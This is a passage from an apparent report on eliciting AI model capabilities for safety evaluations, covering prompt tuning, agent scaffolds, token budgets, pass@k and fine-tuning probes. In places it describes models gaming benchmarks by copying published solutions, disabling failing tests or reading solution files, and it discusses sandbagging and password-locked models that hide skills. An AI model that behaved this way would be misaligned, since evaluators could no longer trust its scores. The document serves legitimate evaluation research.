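Assigning the model a role has worked no better than asking for reasoning. Researchers at the Wharton School tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and Penn Today reports that expert personas gave no consistent gain in accuracy and sometimes made the results worse. Another report from the same laboratory, summarised in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, found that small changes in prompting and evaluation method could greatly alter a model's results. Both findings can be true because a change can help on some questions and hurt on others,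 with no average benefit.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers kept the instructions fixed and reworded the problems. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, had a language model rewrite each in about twenty ways, and had a second model discard any version whose answer had changed. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered every version once. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems. It got only 38.2% of the problems right in every wording, but 99.2% right in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between the last two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points.

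Most of that gap could come from how success is counted. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 21 wordings would average 95% but get all 21 right only 34% of the time. Small rewording errors add up in the same way. If the checking model had missed a changed answer in 2% of the versions, about a third of the problems would contain at least one faulty version. Thakur and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models as writers and checkers and found that the same models were the most fragile, but they did not compare the checks with human judgement. In one example they print, the rewording turns given facts into questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which a person might also have concluded.

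The study is good evidence that a correct answer to one wording of a question does not guarantee a correct answer to another. It is much weaker evidence of how much the average score would change if everyone used a different wording.

### One prompt, many prompts or a tuned prompt

Teams that share a protocol can use one fixed prompt for every model, run many prompts and report the distribution of results, or tune a prompt for each model under an equal budget.

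A fixed prompt takes little effort to use and is easy to check. It works fairly well when all the models reason before answering, but can mislead badly when only some do. On a test of medical calculations in Aali and colleagues' study, o3-mini scored 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21% under the standard prompt of HELM, a widely used benchmarking framework. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude scored 35% and o3-mini 34%, so the original gap mostly reflected which model would reason without being asked.

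A prompt's effect also depends on which model it was tuned for. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt found for each of seven models and tried it on the others. The borrowed prompt raised the score in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of seven other models. If Flash Lite's developer had written the shared protocol and tested the wording on Flash Lite, the protocol would have unintentionally put most of the other models at a disadvantage.

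Reporting a distribution of scores across prompts avoids dependence on a single wording. Song and colleagues give each model's mean and standard deviation over a set of system messages. On one knowledge benchmark, the standard deviation was 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and just over 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matters to anyone planning to build a product on the smaller model. Song and colleagues also convert the spread into a credit grade from AAA to BBB, but they set the boundaries by quartile, so about a quarter of the models receive the lowest grade even if all of them are steady.

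The team still has to choose which prompts to include, and nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts to sample from. Adding prompts of the same kind does not systematically increase the mean or standard deviation of the scores. It does tend to raise the best score and lower the worst, so a protocol that reports those two scores also has to fix the number of prompts.

Tuning a prompt for each model comes closest to measuring what the model can do, and it can reverse a ranking of models. The table shows the share of chess puzzles solved by two of the models that Lesort and colleagues tested, averaged over three runs. GEPA and SIMBA are two of the automatic methods for tuning prompts.

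| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Same one-sentence prompt | 26.3% | 31.7% |
| Tuned for each model with SIMBA | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Tuned for each model with GEPA | 27.0% | 31.5% |

Luna led Flash Lite by 5 points with the fixed prompt and trailed it by 2 with SIMBA. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of puzzles, so Flash Lite's lead might not hold on a new set. There is stronger evidence that Luna's lead disappears, because three other methods also raised Flash Lite to 32% or more when they searched for worked examples.

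If the protocol had specified GEPA instead of SIMBA, Luna would have stayed ahead. Specifying an optimiser therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of prompt with a choice of search method, which can also decide the ranking. A careful protocol would try several methods for each model on the tuning set and use only the best one on the evaluation set.

Aali and colleagues also saw rankings change on five of seven benchmarks when each model received its best prompt. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions for five models on eight tasks and compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. They ran each search only once, so chance may account for some of the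 changes, and they tested no reasoning models. They conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should tune prompts first, which is probably right for that purpose.

An equal budget can mean equal money or an equal number of requests. Under the simple chess prompt, a thousand requests cost $0.17 with Flash Lite and $1.92 with Luna, so $100 buys about 590,000 requests to Flash Lite and 52,000 to Luna. Equal money is the better rule for a misuse assessment, because an attacker has no reason to budget by requests rather than money. Equal requests are fairer for comparing how readily each model responds to tuning.

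Whoever controls all the prompts in a comparison can also abuse tuning to favor one model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied models that turn texts into lists of numbers for use in search. Any of the models could rank first, including the one that had come last, if it got its best prompt and the others got their worst or default prompts. This was a deliberate worst case, but a company that spends a month tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on its rivals' creates a milder form of the same bias.

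For most safety evaluations, it makes sense to report the fixed-prompt score and the tuned score together, so that readers can see how much of the result came from tuning. This takes little extra work because the fixed prompt is already the first row of the evaluator's log.

### How a program searches for a prompt

All automatic methods repeat a cycle in which they propose a prompt, score it, decide what to keep and revise. They differ mainly in what information guides the next proposal. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works roughly as follows:

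1. Run the current prompt on tuning items and collect the transcripts, the scores and written comments on what went wrong.
2. Give all of this to a second language model, which diagnoses the errors and proposes a new prompt.
3. Score the new prompt on the tuning items.
4. Keep every prompt that does best on some part of the tuning set, choose one of them to revise, and repeat until the budget runs out.

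The fourth step explains the "Pareto" in the name. Suppose one prompt for the log test does best on long logs, while another has a lower average but does best on logs with many similar addresses. GEPA keeps the second prompt, which a search that kept only the highest average would discard. A later revision may build on whatever makes that prompt work.

MIPROv2, an earlier method, gets less information from each attempt because it uses only the scores, without any explanation of why a prompt failed. It has a language model write a range of candidate instructions based on a description of the task and the data, and it collects items that the model has already solved to use as worked examples. It then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using a statistical model to predict from the scores so far which combinations are promising, and concentrates the search on those.

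Aali and colleagues compared both methods with HELM's fixed prompt on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The table also includes the plain request for step-by-step reasoning, which requires no search.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step request | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 69.5% |
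| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 67.6% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 76.2% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7% | 68.5% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9% | 66.2% | 68.6% | 55.1% |
| Average | 65.2% | 72.3% | 71.0% | 69.6% |

Both methods beat the fixed prompt on average, but neither beat a request that people had known about for years. Each score has a margin of roughly ±3 points, so many of the differences between columns are uncertain, but Llama's 8-point loss with MIPROv2 is too large to dismiss. For this benchmark, MIPROv2 had only 35 training items and another 35 for checking candidate prompts. A score on 35 items has a standard error of about 8 points, so the search could easily have selected a bad prompt that scored well by chance.

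The gains on current models are smaller still. In the chess study, GEPA raised the average score of six of the eight models, but never by much more than 2 points. Across all methods, 14 of the 47 model-method combinations showed a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about two, so search does work for some models. The whole study cost about $800, or roughly $5 per search or baseline run, so trying a search is easy to justify.

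None of these experiments compared a program with a skilled person given the same time and budget. HELM's prompt is generic, and Lesort and colleagues chose a minimal starting prompt to see what each method could add to it. The results show that search beats a prompt that nobody has spent much effort on, but they leave open whether it beats an expert.

### Searching over scaffolds

The same cycle can search over scaffolds. The program writes a scaffold, runs the model inside it on the tuning items, reads the error messages and transcripts, and rewrites the code. AutoHarness, which Lesort and colleagues contrast with their own work, uses this approach to write helper code that improves a model's play in games. Searching over scaffolds may find larger gains than searching over wording, given the report that pass rates changed roughly fourfold when only the harness changed.

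It also costs more, because an agent may take many steps on each task. If one run on one task costs $2, trying a hundred scaffolds on 48 tasks costs $9,600. The evaluator will probably have to try fewer scaffolds or use fewer tasks, and with fewer tasks she is more likely to pick a scaffold that scored well by chance.

A more serious difficulty is that a scaffold can do the task itself. A search for the best scaffold on the log test would soon find a ten-line script that counts failed logins by address and prints the address with the most. The script would get a perfect score with no contribution from the model. The result is evidence of the model's capability if the model wrote the script during the run, but it reflects the search program if that program supplied the script beforehand. Helper code that lists the legal moves in a game falls between these two cases, and the evaluator has to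 decide whether to allow it before the search begins.

The search will also reward any scaffold that makes cheating easier. The Network lists shortcuts available to models, including looking up benchmark answers online, disabling failing tests and reading solution files left in the test environment. Adding a web browser may raise the score because the model finds useful documentation or because it finds the answers, and the score alone does not show which.

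### What a person still has to supply

Automatic search still requires expertise, because someone has to choose its inputs, the most important of which is the metric. Lesort and colleagues counted a chess puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the reference solution. That is easy to score automatically, but it gives no credit for a good alternative move. They could instead have had the search minimise the strength lost with each move, as judged by a chess engine. In a preliminary check, the two measures ranked the best models and prompts similarly. Most fields have no engine to make that comparison, so evaluators have to judge for themselves whether the score reflects the capability they care about.

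She also has to provide tuning items with reliable answers, and for a method such as GEPA she may have to write the feedback. When a model chose a legal but wrong move, the chess researchers' software returned feedback to reconsider checks, captures, threats and replies. People who knew the game supplied this standard chess advice through the feedback instead of the prompt.

The evaluator also decides which settings the program may change. The chess methods could change instructions and examples but not reasoning effort, although switching reasoning off had a larger effect in Ku's study than any change of wording. If a token limit cut off the longer tallies in the log test, a prompt search might find that asking for shorter tallies raises the score, and it would report a success even though the limit was still too low. A person who had read two or three transcripts would have raised the limit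 at once.

An automatic search may also fail to improve a prompt because its budget is too small. SIMBA returned the original prompt in all three of its searches for Luna, and its output does not show whether it stopped too soon or no better prompt was within its reach. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, six search methods missed a better prompt. The best search raised the model's score from 14.5% to 16.3%, but a prompt found for a much weaker model, Jev 1.13, raised it to 17.6%.

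A protocol can fix the metric, the items and the budget once and keep them for each new model. The search space and the method are harder to fix in advance. SIMBA was best for Flash Lite and GEPA for DeepSeek, so a team that had standardised on either method would have scored lower on the other model. Running every method on every model would solve that problem, and would cost very little for chess puzzles but a considerable amount for agents.

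The last step is to check that a gain is real. Testing on fresh items guards against the inflation from choosing the best of many prompts, but it can't show whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmark the items come from. Lesort and colleagues tested this by having three of the improved models play short games against a strong chess engine, with both the old and new prompts. Flash Lite had gained 7.6 points on the puzzles, the largest improvement in the study, but in play its average loss per move fell only from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, a difference well within the noise.

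## Scaffolds, tools and computing budgets

A prompt determines what a model reads at the start of a task. If the task takes hundreds of steps, the scaffold determines what the model reads at each later step, what actions it can take and when it has to stop. A fault in the scaffold can therefore reduce a model's performance far more than a badly worded prompt. On one well-known benchmark in September 2026, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 36 points.

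### The parts of a scaffold

Every scaffold has a loop. In the simplest, ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. METR (2026) also uses a more elaborate loop, Triframe, in which one instance of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the top-rated action. Publishing the code with a version number specifies either loop exactly, including its instructions to the model, but those instructions can still conflict with the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a web research test whose instructions were to return a blank if the agent could not find the information. The scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate flag. Some models returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores.

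A specification can also list the tools, their descriptions and what each may connect to. A shorter list can work better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which success rose from 80% to 100% after the number of tools was cut from 15 to two. Internet access needs the most care. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software projects. It reports that a frontier model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those successes remained when GitHub was blocked.

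A long task can exceed a model's context length. Some scaffolds use rolling truncation, which drops the oldest messages, and others use compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. A scaffold may also keep or discard the model's private reasoning from earlier steps. A specification can fix all of these choices. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) started compaction at 130,000 tokens for every model. But each model writes its own summary, so the same rule can produce summaries of very different quality.

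Resending a request after a provider's server times out repairs a fault outside the model, and a protocol can simply require it. Letting the model submit a second answer is also called a "retry", but it changes the test. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the extra answers added 25 points when the software reported to the model whether each one was right, and 9 points when it did not. A protocol therefore has to specify the number of submissions, the feedback after each and which submission counts. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any submission was correct, and found that counting only the first or last lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks.

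A scaffold that produces several candidate answers needs a way to choose one, such as a test program, a majority vote or a second model acting as judge. A specification can name the method, but a judge model will still sometimes choose wrongly.

The last part is the message that tells the model how much of its budget remains. METR added such messages when it tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Without them, an agent may stop with most of its tokens unused or run out while still working on its best idea. The wording and frequency of the messages are easy to standardise, but METR did not report how much they helped.

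### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model on a semi-private set of games, using two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
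|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is 35.9 points.

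The harnesses differ in how they handle memory. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to write in the visible notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored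 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then measured a large jump for Astra. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort setting, so a bigger budget does not explain the jump. The Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved. Neither organisation published separate scores for the two memory features, so the contribution of each is unknown.

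ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison because models from every provider get the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result instead measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

Mixing scores from two harnesses gives a false comparison. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated claim to this mistake. The claim was that Astra had scored 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

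For an assessment of misuse, the higher figure is more relevant. OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to its ordinary API customers, so an evaluator who reported only 62.7% would be under-eliciting the model. The table also shows that one bad part can distort how important another seems. Under the Standard harness, reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that effort mattered most. With better memory, effort changed the score by only about 3 points, although scores that close to 100% had little room to vary.

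### How much a larger budget buys

Most tests of agents cap the number of tokens or steps to control costs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, raised those caps on part of their private hacking tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to keep long runs within the model's context length. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. They compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

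Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5 percentage points each, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which most evaluators of frontier models can afford.

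McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, extended the work beyond hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks with one ReAct-style scaffold, five times per task with correctness feedback and five times without. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual published level to a much larger cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Average gain |
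|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The programming gains look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's follow-up article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its small usual budget.

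A fixed token cap understates a model's capabilities most on long tasks. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The cap also affects estimates of the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a given rate. For hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for frontier models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend across models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

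A protocol can tie the budget to the task. In 2024, METR proposed allowing at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the work. At $100 an hour, that would permit at least $4,000 for one attempt at the 20-hour attack. Another approach is to raise the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. The rule is clear enough for any team to apply, but a single lucky run can change the result. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, one additional success during the last doubling adds 0.28 points, a rate of 0.94 points per tenfold increase, so the curve counts as flat. Two additional successes make the rate 1.9, so the curve counts as still rising.

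### Success over several attempts

An intruder who fails once can try again. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 5%, ten attempts succeed at least once 40% of the time, and fifty attempts 92% of the time.

It is reasonable to assume that fresh runs of the same task are independent, as long as they share no notes and no fault such as a broken tool. Using an average success rate over many tasks in the formula causes a bigger error. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and a 10% chance in the other half. Its average is 50%, so the formula predicts a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The correct figure is about 70%, the average of nearly 100% for the first half and 41% for the second. If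 the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, its success rate would stay at 50% however many attempts it made.

An evaluator should therefore calculate pass@*k* separately for each task and then take the average. If *c* of her *n* runs on a task succeeded, an unbiased estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One success in ten runs gives a pass@5 of 50%. Ten failures give zero, although a task with a true success rate of 5% will produce ten straight failures 60% of the time.

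The formula also shows why a total budget is an incomplete specification. In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens is enough for one long attempt or 25 short ones of 2 million each. If every task had a 5% chance of being solved in each short attempt, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. If instead short attempts always solved 5% of the tasks and the rest were impossible in 2 million tokens, the 25 attempts would still solve only 5%.

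Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten attempts and compared the result with one long run. Splitting raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67% to 70%. On FrontierMath, three of the more recent models did worse with the split budget. A protocol has to specify how to divide the tokens, and the best division may differ between benchmarks.

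Pass@*k* also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt, as an intruder can when she has got in. On HealthBench, splitting the budget across several attempts raised the measured success rate from 50% to 78%, but a patient with ten different answers to a medical question may be unable to tell which is best.

Cost limits how many attempts can be made. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs $200 on average, which would deter few serious criminals.

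### Crossing models with scaffolds

Researchers have run several models on several scaffolds to find out how much the scaffold matters in general. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Most of its benchmarks used a single scaffold, but a few allow scaffolds to be compared. On a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds written for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold. The specialised scaffolds did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on software tasks and 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of research papers.

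According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, moving from a specialised software scaffold to a generalist one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than the other two. A shared scaffold can evidently give a fair comparison of some models while badly understating what all of them can do.

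*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of ten models and seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher with their best harness than with their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with one harness and 25.9 with another. No harness was best for every model.

The smaller gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because each combination ran only once. If individual task scores have a standard deviation of 33 points and any two harnesses' scores correlate at 0.5, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses. Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models would help, by choosing a harness for each model on some of the tasks and trying it on the others. This changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points compared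 with one shared harness, although the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points.

Other studies also found that the choice of scaffold had modest effects. METR compared the time horizons of two models on its own general scaffolds and on products from the models' developers. It resampled the results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. For open-weight models, Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. Small studies can report large effects on weak evidence. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a difference of 27 percentage points for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but this was the difference between ten successes and six on a set of 15 tasks.

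Scaffolds with similar total scores can solve different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. Two scaffolds that each solve 60% of a set might solve 75% between them. An attacker could try both, so a safety evaluator has reason to look at the combined figure.

The results suggest that the choice among mature scaffolds matters little if the model can use their tools. The large losses occur when a weaker model cannot, or when the scaffold lacks something the model depends on, such as a memory of its own reasoning.

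### The dispute over a common scaffold

Supporters of a common scaffold want results that people can compare and easily repeat. If every developer uses its own scaffold, readers cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more work on the scaffold. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, only two of the nine benchmarks it covers had results for four or more of its models on the same scaffold. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and the leaderboard's shared software cut that to hours.

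Critics reply that using the same scaffold for every model puts some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so removing both puts them in unfamiliar conditions. A model that had learned to keep good visible notes would lose much less. The choice of API matters too. OpenAI advises developers to use its newer Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions API. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used Chat Completions for all of its OpenAI models, which it ran on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's standard software.

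Common scaffolds also become outdated quickly. When METR (2026) updated its time-horizon estimates in January, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the older ones would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues report that one update to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds.

Supporters have answers to both complaints. Evaluators can write a scaffold that no developer has trained on, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) did with a minimal one called nano-agent, though some models will still have trained on similar tools. Supporters can also cite METR's finding that scaffolds optimised for a model did no better than general ones. METR tested this on two models, however, and the optimised scaffolds were products that may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex,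 for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user. When a scaffold becomes outdated, evaluators can number each version and run a few models on both the old and new ones so that results can be compared.

Critics would prefer to give every developer the same budget and let each use its best scaffold. The main difficulty is checking the result. ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness preserves for Astra, so the transcript omits part of what the model used. A small developer might also lose only because it had fewer engineers.

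The argument depends largely on how often a common scaffold leaves out something important. METR's results suggest that this is uncommon for software tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can greatly lower a model's score. An evaluator cannot know whether it has happened until she tries a second scaffold. ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels, which seems the right policy. For Astra, the second set of runs cost about $20,000 per effort setting. In safety tests, the common scaffold gives a useful comparison with earlier models, but nobody should declare a model incapable until it has also failed with the features its developer recommends.

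### Finding the missing part

Deciding which feature a model lacks still takes judgement. OpenAI's researchers began with ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model, then read some of Sol's attempts and at first got the same impression. Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress, as a weak player would. But the researchers knew how their models normally ran, and they noticed that the harness was discarding Sol's reasoning, which made it slow because it had to work out the rules again before every move. Once they had found the cause, they needed only three short lines of advice to remedy it.

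METR faced a similar decision with o1-preview and o1. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used one basic scaffold for most models but a slightly different one for these two, because they seemed to struggle with tools. Evaluators could not write a rule specifying exactly how much difficulty justifies a change. If they adapt the scaffold only for models that do worse than expected, their expectations will influence the results.

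A protocol can help by listing common scaffold features and requiring a test of each. Six features that are either on or off give 64 possible scaffolds, and testing them all would have caught the discarded reasoning if it had been on the list. But the next model may depend on a feature that no current list includes.

The evaluator then has to decide whether an improvement is general or fitted to the test. Retaining a model's reasoning is general, since it involves no knowledge of puzzles and OpenAI does it in its own products. A tool that turned each ARC-AGI-3 screen into a list of objects would be fitted to the test. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code, and Astra itself wrote board readers and a maze solver for particular games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers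 had no code interpreter. That is right for a comparison with people, but an evaluator who wants to know what Astra can do on an ordinary computer should let it write programs.

Testing a scaffold on separate tasks catches some of its overfitting to the tasks it was developed on. METR developed its scaffolds on tasks outside the main test suite for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues found a worse problem with a scaffold in the official repository of a customer-service benchmark. Its worked examples included items from the test itself. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

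How much the test tasks should differ from the tasks used for tuning depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. A tool for inspecting network traffic belongs in a test of hacking if it helps on networks that the evaluator did not use for tuning, since a real intruder would have one. It doesn't also need to help with unrelated tasks such as chess. The test should not include a prompt that helps only because the password file is hidden in the same folder on every network in the benchmark, but an evaluator who has never worked on a real network might not recognize that the prompt has this flaw.

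## Fine-tuning probes

A model may have a skill even if it fails a test with every prompt and scaffold an evaluator tries. The evaluator may have missed the right prompt, or the model may be sandbagging. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model a little further and test it again. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach to recovering hidden capabilities. It has worked well on models in which researchers had hidden a skill themselves. A higher score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret, though, because even one example can sometimes teach a model to pass a test.

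### From a quick gain to a hidden skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a reasonable prompt must not supply the skill itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary.

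A fine-tuning probe works because a few examples contain little information. A model can't learn to program from one solved programming problem. If it trains on that problem and can then solve hundreds of different ones, it almost certainly had most of the skill already.

This inference is weaker the more easily the training could have taught the skill. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden skill. She expects a large gain 90% of the time if the skill is present and 10% of the time if it is absent. A large gain then raises the probability of a hidden skill to 69%. If her training data could teach the skill from scratch, so that she expects a large gain 45% of the time even when the skill is absent, the same gain raises the probability only to 33%.

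The probe in the log test had this weakness, because a few hundred worked logs may be enough to teach the model a method of tallying. This matters if outsiders can only send the model prompts, because a score that came from teaching then overstates what they could do. If they can download and train it, they can teach it the skill too, so the score after training is the relevant one.

### Separating elicitation from teaching

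The simplest control is to use fewer examples. If four logs produce nearly the same gain as four hundred, the examples are less likely to have taught the model the skill. The evaluator can also train the model on an unrelated task, such as tidying spreadsheets, and see whether its score on the logs rises. A third control is to give the same training to a weaker model that she believes lacks the skill. If the weaker model gains just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill.

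Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that accuracy and training curves do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching, and propose measuring how much information a model absorbs. Just before the model trains on an example, the evaluator records the probability it gives to the correct answer and converts this to a cost in bits. A model guessing among four options gives the answer a probability of 1/4, which costs 2 bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. With *ℓᵢ* as the cost of example *i* on first sight and *L* as the average cost of new examples after training, the excess description length is

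EDL = Σ (*ℓᵢ* − *L*), summed over the training examples.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the loss of both falls from 2 bits per question to 0.2. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for ten questions and then drops to 0.2, so it absorbs about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily throughout training and averages 0.9 bits above its final value, so it absorbs about 900 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the first model probably had the skill already, while the second probably learned it during training.

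The measure has complications. A model that is only learning the answer format also improves quickly at first, a single example can rule out many possible rules at once, and the result depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, but an evaluator would still have to decide how many bits are too many to count as elicitation.

### Models with a password

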